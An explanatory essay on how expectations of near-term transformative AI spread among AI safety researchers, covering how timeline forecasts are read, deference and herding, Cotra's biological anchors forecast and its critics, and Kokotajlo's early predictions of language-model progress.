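# How expectations of near-term transformative AI spread among AI safety researchers

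## What a short timeline is, and how the community's expectations have moved

AI safety is the field that tries to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing large-scale harm, through misuse or because people lose control of it. Researchers in the field have long tried to estimate when AI will match or exceed human experts, and they call such an estimate a timeline. In 2020 the community's best-known forecast, by Ajeya Cotra of the funder Open Philanthropy, gave a 50% chance that AI would transform the world by about 2050. By November 2026 a prominent group of forecasters expected AI to outdo the world's best human AI researchers during 2027.

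The people who make and use these estimates form a loose community. Some work on safety teams at the companies that build the most capable systems, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Others work at nonprofits such as METR, which measures what AI models can do, in university groups, or in government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Philanthropic funders pay for much of the work outside the companies, and the most important has been Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving. Much of the argument takes place in public on two websites, LessWrong, which grew out of a group blog about human reasoning, and the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, which serves a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time.

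The field was tiny in 2015, when GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* listed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute, each with a budget of about $1 million a year, and a couple of newer organisations. By 2025 AI safety organisations had the equivalent of roughly 1,100 full-time staff, up from about 400 in 2022. The 2025 figure excludes academics who do such work without the label. Most people in the field in 2025 had therefore joined within about three years. When a community grows this fast, recruitment can change its average opinion even if no member changes their mind.

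### Reading a timeline

A timeline is a probability distribution over when a stated level of AI will arrive. Suppose that at the end of 2026 a forecaster divides her probability among future periods like this.

| Arrival | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 18% | 28% |
| 2029 | 13% | 41% |
| 2030 | 9% | 50% |
| 2031 to 2040 | 30% | 80% |
| After 2040, or never | 20% | 100% |

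Her mode, the year she thinks arrival is most likely, is 2028. Her median, the date by which she thinks arrival is as likely as not, is the end of 2030. Her 10th percentile, the date by which she thinks there is a 10% chance of arrival, is the end of 2027. She could truthfully give any of these years as "her timeline". If she says 2028, her listeners may be surprised that she sees a 72% chance that the AI won't have arrived by the end of that year.

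Real forecasts tend to have this lopsided shape, since AI cannot arrive earlier than today but may arrive very late. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord examined Daniel Kokotajlo's probability distribution for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, thought 2028 was the most likely year but gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval, from the 10th to the 90th percentile, ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord thought a sensible policymaker would take this as an admission that nobody knows, and would be closer to the truth than someone who wrote down "four years".

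The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group to which Kokotajlo belongs, complains in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) that the Washington Post compared the group's earlier mode with Kokotajlo's newer median. In a distribution with a long right-hand tail, the median is later than the mode, so such a comparison shows a delay even if the forecast has not changed.

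The 10th percentile of a forecast matters to anyone who has to prepare for transformative AI arriving early. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked published AI researchers when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). The combined answer gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Someone worried about catastrophe can cite 2027 while a sceptic cites 2047, and both will have read the survey correctly. Ord suspects that much of the disagreement about timelines comes from people describing different parts of similar distributions.

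A short timeline puts substantial probability on transformative AI arriving in the next few years, though its median can be later. Ord's median was 2038, but he gave transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving within five years.

### Which AI, and doing what

A forecast date also means little unless the forecaster defines the milestone. The narrowest milestone now in common use is the Automated Coder, which Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, defined as AI so useful for programming that the leading AI company would rather lose its human engineers than stop using AI to write code. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) defined the Superhuman AI Researcher as AI so capable that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on the AI than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI.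 They used the term Top-Expert-Dominating AI for systems that beat top human experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work.

That last milestone is close to what many people mean by artificial general intelligence (AGI), though definitions range from AI that can do nearly all cognitive work to AI that can do nearly all human work of any kind. By the end of 2025, this vagueness had become a practical problem. In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra discussed policy writer Dean Ball's view that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was already basically AGI. She disagreed, pointing out that the model could not yet run a vending machine at a profit, but she did not think the dispute was worth much effort and said she tries to avoid the term.

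Transformative AI is a different sort of milestone because it is defined by its consequences. Holden Karnofsky introduced it at Open Philanthropy. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016) defines it as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or larger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. AI could qualify by speeding up science in a few fields while lacking many human abilities, so in principle transformative AI might come before AGI. It might also come after AGI if companies and governments are slow to use capable systems.

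The choice of milestone shifts a single forecaster's date by perhaps a year or so. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median was late 2029 for the Automated Coder and December 2030 for AI that beats experts at virtually all tasks, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The gap widens when the milestone includes physical work. Cotra proposed as a milestone a self-sufficient AI population, meaning AI systems together with the chips, robots, factories and power plants they would need to keep copying themselves if every human died. She thought this more likely than not within ten years. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee replied that his median was 50 years and that he saw less than a 10% chance within 20.

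Even a change of wording can move a forecast by decades. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace's team surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 of them, or 21%, replied. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. For the full automation of labour, the 50% point was 122 years away. Grace's 2023 survey also produced much later dates for automating all occupations than for automating all tasks. In *Shrinking AGI timelines*, the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours found the 2023 gap hard to explain, since occupations are just bundles of tasks. It guessed that respondents may have pictured a world that keeps a few human jobs, such as priest, or may not have thought very carefully.

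The same review criticises the definition of AGI on Metaculus, a website that combines the predictions of many forecasters. The definition includes robotic abilities, which could make the predicted date later, but leaves out long independent projects and new scientific insight, so a system might meet it and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

A timeline may end when a capability arrives or when its effects do. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspected that many people who are relaxed about AI risk now expect AGI very soon but expect it to transform the physical world only slowly. Two people who both say "AGI by 2030" may therefore disagree about nearly everything that follows. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, listed other end points people have in mind when they talk about timelines, including the moment after which human decisions can no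 longer change the outcome.

### Independent impressions, deference and herding

Forecasters also read each other, and the community uses the term "independent impression" for what a person would believe from the arguments and evidence alone. Michael Aird's *Independent impressions* (2021) adds that the impression may take in the reasons other people give, but not the mere fact that they hold the view. The EA Forum's *Independent impression* traces the idea to a comment on the blog Overcoming Bias in which Rolf Nelson regretted that there was no accepted name for the opinion people held before they factored in everyone else's.

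Deference means moving towards another person's view because that person holds it. It is often reasonable, as when a patient accepts a diagnosis. Aird thought that a person's all-things-considered belief should probably take deference into account. The EA Forum's *epistemic humility* notes that both philosophers and game theorists have studied when and how far a rational agent should defer.

Herding is when people's views converge more than their shared evidence would explain, because they copy each other. It can happen even when every step is sensible. Suppose a researcher's own reading of the evidence points to 2045, but she settles on 2037 because she respects a colleague who says 2030. A newcomer who hears "2037" and "2030" may count two separate judgements in favour of the 2030s, although about half the weight behind the researcher's 2037 is her colleague's opinion. He also sees almost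 nothing of the evidence that pointed her to 2045. If he now announces 2033, the next person will hear three people predicting the 2030s.

Agreement by itself cannot show whether this has happened, because good evidence also brings people together.

### From 2016 to November 2026

These are some of the dated points along the way.

| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
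| May 2016 | Karnofsky | Transformative AI | At least 10% within 20 years |
| 2016 | AI researchers, in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* | Every task, better and more cheaply | 50% by 2061 |
| 2020 | Ajeya Cotra | Transformative AI | 50% by about 2050 |
| 2020 | Metaculus, cited by 80,000 Hours | AGI, including robotics | Median about 50 years away |
| 2022 | AI researchers, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* | Every task, better and more cheaply | 50% by 2060 |
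| 2023 | AI researchers, in the same work | Every task, better and more cheaply | 50% by 2047 |
| January 2025 | Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, quoted by Forethought | Smarter than almost all humans at almost all things | Most likely 2026 or 2027 |
| February 2026 | Metaculus, cited by 80,000 Hours | AGI, including robotics | 50% by 2033 |
| November 2026 | Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely during 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown |
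| November 2026 | Lifland and colleagues | All white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |

Reading down the table exaggerates the change, because the milestones differ and Karnofsky's entry is a 10% date while most of the others are medians. Following a single question over time is safer. The published researchers, most of whom have no connection with the safety community, brought their 50% date forward by only one year between 2016 and 2022, then by thirteen years between 2022 and 2023. On Metaculus the median fell from half a century away to a few years away, though the predicted date then slipped by two years in the twelve months to February 2026. Kokotajlo's median also moved later, from 2027 to the end of 2030, before moving earlier again in 2026.

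Expectations still differed. Mowshowitz, a widely read commentator on AI, put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worried that some people were "taking this too far too fast".

As expected dates for advanced AI have moved closer, the meanings of "short" and "long" timelines have changed. In *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* (2025), Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, recalled that before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, people with "short" timelines argued that extremely advanced AI might be 10 or 20 years away, and that work should start at once because preparation could take just as long. People with "long" timelines replied that there was no sign of such AI within the next 30 years or so, and that attention belonged on the harms of existing systems. To illustrate earlier expectations, Toner cited an 8,500-word post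 from 2016 defending a better than 10% chance of advanced AI by 2036. By 2025, she put the range of current projections, including those of traditional sceptics, at three to twenty years, so a forecast once considered radical had become conservative. For example, Ege Erdil, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, gave a median of about 20 years to the full automation of remote work. This puts him at the long end of the debate among AI forecasters, although he observed that most people would find it quite aggressive.

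One reader of Toner's post objected that timelines had become short mainly among people in tech circles. The reader wrote that two months earlier, someone had asked a room of computational physicists whether AI could soon replace them, and they had laughed. The physicists and the technologists had been listening to different people. The physicists may not have known the latest models, or the technologists may not have known physics.

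The difficulty goes back to the first row of the table. Karnofsky thought expert surveys and trend lines gave him little to go on, and he put more weight on long, undocumented conversations with a few technical advisers. He named three of them, all close friends, acknowledged that they were not a representative sample, and warned of the risk of relying on them too heavily. One was Dario Amodei, who went on to lead Anthropic and become one of the most prominent advocates of very short timelines. Karnofsky's reliance on those conversations was surely based partly on evidence and partly on deference, since the advisers had reasons to offer and he also trusted their judgement.

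Ten years later the mixture looks much the same. Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, shortened his median by three years in 2024 and attributed the change at least partly to spending time around people with shorter timelines. In November 2026 the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström was already shortening his timelines because of recent events when he heard an interview with the safety researcher Paul Christiano. In *Timelines are getting crazy short*, Häggström (2026) passed on Christiano's arguments about AI systems that improve themselves, and also his credentials, which meant that "his words carry considerable weight". A reader who shortens a timeline after reading Häggström is responding to the arguments, to Christiano's standing and to Häggström's reaction. These examples leave open how much of the community's movement since 2016 came from evidence and how much from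 people listening to each other.

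## A forecast built on computing power, and the authority it acquired

Karnofsky's 2016 estimate rested largely on conversations that nobody had written down. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, his colleague Ajeya Cotra (2020) produced a forecast that laid out its assumptions one by one. The forecast grew out of discussions with two of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, but Cotra warned readers not to take it as the view of either man.

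She treated computing power as the main bottleneck on AI, so she asked how much computation it would take to train a transformative system and when somebody would be able to pay for it. She used "transformative" to mean something like raising world economic growth from about 3% a year to about 30%. Computation is measured in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³ of them to train.

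### Six guesses at the computation needed

To answer the first question, Cotra used quantities from biology, which she called anchors. The simplest is a human lifetime. She estimated that a brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second and that a person takes about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to reach peak productivity, for a total of 10²⁴ operations. But machines learn far less efficiently than children do (GPT-3 was trained on about a hundred lifetimes' worth of text), so she set the median a thousand times higher.

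The largest anchor is evolution. Cotra assumed that the first neurons appeared about 10¹⁶ seconds ago and that about 10²¹ animals had been alive at any moment since, most of them with nervous systems no more powerful than a nematode worm's, at 10⁴ operations a second. Multiplying these figures gives a total of 10⁴¹ operations.

Between these extremes lie three anchors based on the size of the brain, which together carry most of the weight. For these she used a formula:

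training computation = F × H × N

F is the number of operations the model performs per second of its own experience, which she put at 10¹⁶, ten times the figure for the brain. N is the number of training examples, which depends on how many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) the model has. She assumed that doubling the parameters would require about 1.7 times as many examples. H is the "horizon", roughly how long the model must act before it gets feedback on how well it did. This is about a second for predicting the next word of a text, but might be years for learning to master a new profession.

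Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty, and thought anything from one second to several years plausible. Because the computation required is proportional to the horizon, lengthening it from half a minute to a year raises the estimate a millionfold. She therefore made separate estimates for the brain-sized network with short, medium and long horizons. For her remaining anchor, the genome, she kept a horizon of years but assumed that the model needs only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.

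| Anchor | Basis | Median operations needed, 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Brain activity from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, examples of about 30 seconds | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, examples of about 9 hours | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, examples of about a year | 10³⁸ | 15% |
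| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these is enough | | | 10% |

The lifetime figure is higher than a thousand times 10²⁴ because Cotra made a further correction. She reasoned that if 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ operations were enough, some rich company would already have trained such a model and made a fortune. She therefore ruled out everything below 10²³ and lowered the probability of everything up to 10²⁷.

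She chose the weights by her own judgement and acknowledged that a reasonable person might choose very different ones. She gave an 80% chance that the computing power in the long-horizon estimate, or less, would be enough, but could see how someone might say one in three.

### What somebody could afford, year by year

The second half of the model consists of three projections. Cotra assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion by 2025, and that spending would then double about every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy. She based this ceiling on past megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project. She also assumed that a dollar bought 10¹⁷ operations in 2020, and that this number would double every two and a half years. Better algorithms would halve the computation required every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor, until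 they had cut it by a factor of 100 to 100,000.

A simplified version of the forecast treats each anchor as a single number and counts its full weight once the largest budget can buy that many operations. In 2040 the budget is about $180 billion and a dollar buys 2.6 × 10¹⁹ operations, so the budget can buy about 5 × 10³⁰. The short-horizon requirement has by then fallen below 10³⁰, which is affordable. The medium-horizon requirement has fallen a thousandfold to 3 × 10³¹, which is still more than the budget can buy.

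| Year | Largest budget | Operations it buys | Anchors within reach | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | $6 billion | 10²⁸ | Lifetime | 5% |
| 2040 | $180 billion | 5 × 10³⁰ | Lifetime, short horizon | 25% |
| 2050 | $500 billion (at the ceiling) | 2 × 10³² | Lifetime, short horizon, genome, medium horizon | 65% |

In Cotra's full model, each anchor is a wide distribution covering many powers of ten, so the probability rises in a smooth curve instead of steps. The blogger Scott Alexander gave the main results in his review, Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022): a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. The stripped-down version gives too high a probability for 2050 because it counts the whole medium-horizon anchor as soon as its median comes within reach.

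Cotra also published an aggressive setting of the model, with a median of 2040, and a conservative one, with a median of 2090. All these dates are estimates of when the computation becomes affordable, which she used as a stand-in for the arrival of transformative AI. Her personal median was about 2050 (2055 in one interview), with roughly a 15% chance by 2036.

### The revision of 2022

In August 2022 Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI earlier, to about 2040, and raised her probability that it would arrive by 2036 from 15% to 35%. Her odds for 2036 went from 15:85 to 35:65, increasing by a factor of about three, so she was treating two years of news and reflection as about three times more likely if transformative AI arrives by then than if it doesn't.

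She listed her reasons roughly in order of importance, and the first few were changes in how she thought about the problem. She had pictured a transformative system as one that could do nearly everything a remote worker can do, especially scientific research. Now she thought it would be enough to automate most AI research, since the faster progress that followed would soon deliver the rest. This lower bar also made long horizons less important, because an AI that writes code for machine-learning experiments gets quick feedback and may never need to learn a new skill from scratch. She gave more weight to the possibility that simply scaling up language models to about the size of a brain would be enough, and she allowed for profits from early AI products to bring more money into chips and research than the old trends implied.

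She listed observations of the world lower down. AI had kept improving with scale, and on some benchmarks it had beaten forecasters' expectations. She had also underestimated, by a factor of nearly ten, how much computation a dollar bought in 2020. A few things pointed the other way. DeepMind's Chinchilla results implied that a model of a given size needed more training data than she had assumed, and companies had been slower than she expected to turn language models into products.

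So the ten-year shift in the best-known forecast came more from argument than from new data. Several of the arguments came out of discussions with others in the field, including Christiano, Kokotajlo and the researcher Carl Shulman, whom she credited by name. She wasn't strictly deferring to them, since she adopted the reasons and could explain them. But she was frank about the pressure around her. For two years people had constantly told her that her timelines were too long and hardly ever that they were too short, although most economists and machine-learning researchers would have said the opposite. Most of her friends had a strong intuition that AI was coming soon. She also felt some pressure against a large revision, because it would make her earlier self look unreasonable.

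### How a draft became the reference

Cotra posted the work on LessWrong in September 2020 as *Draft report on AI timelines*. She described the numbers as very much in flux, said they did not yet reflect Open Philanthropy's institutional view, and asked people not to share the report's key graphics on Facebook or Twitter. More than a hundred later posts and comments on LessWrong and the EA Forum link to it, some as recent as mid-2026.

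Part of the report's appeal was that readers could identify exactly where they disagreed with it. Cotra published the model as code and a spreadsheet, so a reader who disagreed with her about horizons could change that number and get a new date. Kokotajlo did this, and recalls ending up with a median of around 2030. In a comment under the draft, he called the report the best thing anyone had written about AI timelines, compared it to the climate models scientists use instead of just extending a temperature chart, and argued that everybody's timeline should be a variation on it. People who took his advice could disagree about the date by twenty years and still be using versions of Cotra's model.

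The length of Cotra's report also added to its authority. At 169 pages it looked thorough, and few people had time to check it. Alexander noted that a number of summaries had appeared, and he wrote one himself. When LessWrong's editors compiled a printed volume of the site's best writing, they included his review as a shorter replacement for both Cotra's report and the main critique of it. Many readers probably encountered the forecast only as a date and a paragraph of explanation. By 2022, adopting other people's timelines was common enough that researchers in the community ran a survey asking people whom they deferred to.

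The forecast also drew authority from its sponsor, Open Philanthropy, which had about $20 billion by Alexander's account. Karnofsky, who helped to run Open Philanthropy, promoted the work on his blog, Cold Takes. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, he described Cotra's forecast as the one he found most informative and the biggest input to his thinking about timelines that didn't depend on trusting somebody. In 2016, by contrast, he had relied on three friends. Another post, *Where AI forecasting stands today*, explains that Open Philanthropy had produced many of its forecasting reports to inform its own grants, so anyone hoping for a grant had a reason to know Cotra's forecast, whether or not they believed it.

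Cotra's forecast had few rivals, and the funder had paid for one of the main ones. That rival ignored the details of the technology and based its estimates only on how long people had been trying to build transformative AI, how much effort they had put in, and the fact that they hadn't yet succeeded. Cold Takes gives its central estimates as 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Surveys of AI researchers, the other obvious source, gave a 50% chance by around 2060. Cotra's forecast was earlier than both.

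The forecast drew criticism during the organisation's own review process. The economist David Roodman read a draft in April 2020, and *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors* mainly criticises its "ecumenical" approach. His review was not added to the public folder until 2022, when the forecast had already been in circulation for two years.

### Yudkowsky's objection, and the number that turned out to matter

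The best-known attack was the 2021 essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong and has long argued that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone.

Yudkowsky argued that the anchors have nothing to do with what they are supposed to measure. As Alexander's review retells it, AI scientists working in laboratories and nematodes being eaten by other nematodes are such different ways of designing a mind that the computing power one needs is no guide to what the other needs. Yudkowsky also argued that people kept producing biological estimates that failed, and he predicted that two years before the end of the world somebody would publish another one showing that AGI was 30 years off. Against this, Cotra had tried to show that the same method, applied in earlier years, would also have pointed to about 2050, which would mean the date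 had not been receding.

Yudkowsky's more constructive argument was about new ideas. Nobody could have built an aeroplane in 1900 at any price, but plenty of people could by 1920, and a model that treats progress as a steady fall in costs cannot account for that change. He reasoned that either the current approach would succeed early or the many people looking for a better one would find it before the 2050s, and both possibilities implied a date earlier than Cotra's. He gave few numbers of his own, apart from a not entirely serious even-odds bet on 2030 with the economist Bryan Caplan.

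Karnofsky replied that most of the critique was aimed at assumptions the report did not make. He had already argued in Cold Takes' *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that the method was useful, though he agreed with most of the weaknesses people had pointed out. This is a reasonable defence of the model, but it partly supports Yudkowsky's case. If brute force would probably be enough by about 2050, and cleverer methods might get there sooner, a best guess should fall somewhat before 2050, the date people repeated.

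The other reply was that the model already had a term for better algorithms, and that the forecast wasn't very sensitive to it. Later evidence weakened this reply. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, written in February 2026, Alexander compared the assumptions with what had happened since 2020, using an analysis by John Crox based on Epoch AI's data. Cotra had come close on spending and the price of hardware, so she had more or less foreseen the boom in data centres. But she had assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, and they improved by about 200%. The effective computation behind the largest models grew 10.7-fold each year instead of the 3.6-fold she had expected, a difference that compounds to a factor of more than 200 over five years.

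The mistake can be traced to Cotra's main source, a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, and to her adjustment of its result. Hernandez and Brown retrained six image-recognition systems dating from 2012 to 2019 and found that the computation needed to match the 2012 system's performance halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers could not aim at it directly, as they had at the image-recognition benchmark. Without that adjustment, her estimate of algorithmic progress would have been nearly 70% a year, closer but still far too low. She had said in the report that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main component.

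In the simplified model above, the medium-horizon anchor comes within reach in 2044 under Cotra's assumptions. The date moves to 2033 if the computation required instead falls threefold every year, without her limit on how far algorithms can improve. Crox recalculated Tom Davidson's 2023 successor to Cotra's model using Epoch's figures, which moved its median from 2043 to 2030.

Alexander concluded that Yudkowsky was wrong about the route, since no new paradigm had appeared, but that his argument for a date before 2050 was right. The worms and genomes that attracted so much mockery made little difference to the forecast, because the extreme anchors roughly cancel out. Marius Hobbhahn of the evaluation group Apollo Research had raised a more serious problem with the model's confidence. Cotra gave the anchors wide distributions but entered the rates of progress as fixed numbers. The final curve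 therefore left out the uncertainty about algorithms that she had acknowledged in words, and it gave less than a 10% chance to a timeline as short as those common in 2026.

### Did it hold the funder back?

Yudkowsky later made a broader accusation in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. He wrote that Open Philanthropy and much of effective altruism, especially its Oxford branch, had held badly reasoned views about timelines and the odds of catastrophe. He said these views were "in control of funding" and that the people who held them had promoted them at the expense of saner ones. He invited people to prove him wrong. In the comments, he blamed Cotra less than the people who had commissioned and cited her work, and said his 2021 critique had roughly no effect on them.

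One of several commenters who took up the invitation recalled that in 2020 many effective altruists had even longer timelines than Cotra, and that some thought it quite likely that transformative AI would not come before 2100. The funder's other forecast and the surveys of AI researchers support this recollection. For those readers, the report was a reason to expect transformative AI sooner. Cotra claimed no great confidence in her forecast, and changed it by ten years within two years.

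Another commenter argued that forecasters can err in both directions, and that Cotra deserves some credit for countering the people predicting AGI by 2027 if they prove to be much too early. This defence works only if those predictions fail. The commenter thought AI capable of destroying humanity was about equally likely to arrive before or after 2037.

Kokotajlo offered a different defence, saying that his own, much shorter forecasts built on Cotra's. Yudkowsky, unimpressed, asked why people shouldn't admit that intuition comes first if the same model gives 2030 or 2050 depending on who chooses its inputs. Kokotajlo answered that playing with the model had changed his intuitions, though he found it hard to tell which had influenced the other more. His case is awkward for both sides, since the report that supposedly kept timelines long also helped persuade one of the most influential advocates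 of short ones.

The public forecasts may not have reflected everything the funder's circle believed. A LessWrong commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* recalled a private talk in 2018 at which two people close to Open Philanthropy said they wanted to take short timelines seriously but insisted on confidentiality. This is one person's memory, and the commenter would not name the speakers. If the account is accurate, people close to the funder were considering short timelines two years before Cotra's report made 2050 the commonly quoted date.

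Cotra's 2022 revision gives the most direct evidence of how the forecast affected funding. She wrote that shorter timelines should in theory move funds towards AI and away from areas such as preventing pandemics, but would change little in practice. Even with a median of 2050, Open Philanthropy had wanted to spend more on AI risk than it could find and assess good grants for. This suggests that the late date did not hold down total spending, though a funder expecting AI in 2035 might still have chosen different projects. Cotra expected shorter timelines to have a larger effect on how she talked to people, because she would be less sheepish about urgency when she tried to recruit them.

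## Trust earned by early, accurate forecasts of language-model progress

Nobody can check a forecast about 2050 for decades, so people in the AI safety community often decide whose long-range forecasts to believe by looking at who was right about recent chatbots. Kokotajlo has the best-known record.

### A story about 2026, written in 2021

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out, *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021) presented an imaginary year-by-year history of AI from 2022 to 2026. Kokotajlo wrote his best guess for 2022, assumed it had come true, asked what would probably follow in 2023, and so on. For the falling cost of training, he used Cotra's projections but sped them up by about half. He expected the real world to depart from the story quickly.

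The assessments below draw mainly on two later reviews. *Evaluating what 2026 looks like so far* (Jonny Spicer, 2025) scores the predictions for 2022 to 2024 one by one. *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Clara Collier, 2026) goes through the story with Kokotajlo.

| Year in the story | Prediction | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | "The hype is building" | Nobody can measure this | Too vague |
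| 2022 | Companies turn language models into chatbots that people enjoy and will pay for | ChatGPT came out that November | Right |
| 2023 | The biggest models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and revenue covers this within about a year | Costs passed $100 million, and OpenAI was earning $2 billion a year by December | Right |
| 2023 | Almost half the AI risk community thinks "some sort of point-of-no-return" will probably come by 2030 | The phrase has no agreed meaning | Too vague |
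| 2024 | The US and China fight over chips, with export controls | The US restricted exports in late 2022 | Right, but two years late |
| 2024 | Nobody trains a substantially bigger model | Companies turned towards efficiency but did train some bigger models | Disputed |
| 2024 | New factories ease the chip shortage | Most factories ran late and the shortage got worse | Wrong |
| 2024 | AI propaganda becomes powerful and widespread | Kokotajlo thinks he "basically missed this" | Wrong |
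| 2025 | AI plays Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, as well as experts | An AI called Cicero did so in 2022, against people who didn't know it was an AI | Right, but three years late |
| 2025 | Developers gain more by letting models run longer before answering than by making them bigger | They did | Right |
| 2026 | AI assistants finally do useful paid work | They do | Right |
| 2026 | Assistants become popular partly because they play video games with their users | This proved too expensive to be worth offering | Wrong |
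| 2026 | The internet splits into rival political territories, each with its own AI | It has not | Wrong |

Spicer found 35 predictions by Kokotajlo for the first three years, 2022 to 2024. His yearly figures add up to 19 right, 9 ambiguous or partly right and 7 wrong, though his row of totals gives the last two as 8 and 6, apparently by mistake. Kokotajlo was less accurate about later years, getting 7 of 9 predictions right for 2022 and 7 of 16 for 2024. Spicer also rated how difficult each prediction was, and he considered all the clearly wrong ones at least speculative.

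Spicer's scores are rough. He spent about an hour on them, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several after showing them to Kokotajlo's colleague Lifland, who didn't review every prediction or endorse every score. Other judges would have come to different totals. Spicer thought the prediction that models would stop growing in 2024 was one of the most impressive, while Collier counted it among the misses. Spicer thought the prediction that hype would fade in 2024 was one of the worst, but a LessWrong reader replied that it was completely right.

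Kokotajlo's forecasts were good on what the technology would be able to do and how developers would improve it, but much worse on politics and how fast people can build factories. Spicer noticed the same difference.

Kokotajlo's prediction about the AI risk community is too vague to score. He thought its timelines would shorten partly because of "various arguments percolating around" and partly because people would find it uncanny to talk to the new chatbots.

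### From blog post to credential

In April 2025, Scott Alexander began *Introducing AI 2027*, his Astral Codex Ten post on Kokotajlo's new forecast, by describing Kokotajlo's 2021 post. He wrote, "He got it all right", then softened the claim in the next line and listed some errors. He added that others had also noticed the 2021 post's accuracy, and that OpenAI hired Kokotajlo a year after it appeared.

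The dates make it unlikely that OpenAI hired Kokotajlo because his predictions had come true. A year after the post, only the predictions for 2022 could be even partly checked, and ChatGPT had not yet appeared. If the post helped him get the job, it was probably because people at OpenAI thought it was well reasoned. Others were already recommending it on those grounds, and by October 2022 a LessWrong list of resources for new alignment researchers linked to it.

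By 2025, Kokotajlo's 2021 post had become a credential. The summary of *AI 2027*, reproduced on the EA Forum, lists "previous forecasting successes" among the things that informed the scenario, alongside trend extrapolation and war games. When 80,000 Hours made a video about the scenario, the narrator introduced Kokotajlo and immediately described what he had done in 2021.

Early forecasts can win trust because anyone can compare an old blog post with the news, whereas few readers can judge a model of how AI might speed up its own development. Collier found some of *AI 2027* implausible, then reread Kokotajlo's 2021 story and became nervous because it had turned out "pretty right". She asked him how much this should increase her confidence that he was generally right. "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either," he said. A reader persuaded by his track record is still deferring to him,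 though for a better reason than his fame.

### Gwern's case for scale

Kokotajlo's story depended on language models continuing to improve as developers made them bigger. The essayist Gwern Branwen had argued a year earlier, in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, that they would. He was writing about GPT-3, which OpenAI had announced in May 2020 to little public interest. GPT-3 was 117 times as large as its predecessor, GPT-2, and could learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, although nobody had designed it to do so.

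In Gwern's explanation, these models learn by predicting the next piece of a text. A model first learns which letters are common, then which words exist, then which words go together. After that, its remaining mistakes are about meaning. Predicting whether ice cream in a freezer will "melt" or "freeze", for example, requires some knowledge of freezers. A small model can predict passably from memorised phrases, but a large one trained on enough varied text sees more cases than it can memorise, so learning the general rule becomes more efficient. He concluded that developers could get much more intelligent behaviour out of simple networks just by making them larger and training them on more data.

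He also had a formula. OpenAI's researchers had found that a model's prediction error, called its loss, falls smoothly as the computation used in training increases:

loss = 2.57 × C^(−0.048)

C is computation, measured in days of work at 10¹⁵ operations a second. Increasing computation tenfold cuts the loss by about 10%, and increasing it a thousandfold cuts the loss by about 28%. GPT-3's loss was close to the trend line for smaller models, and the gains showed no sign of running out.

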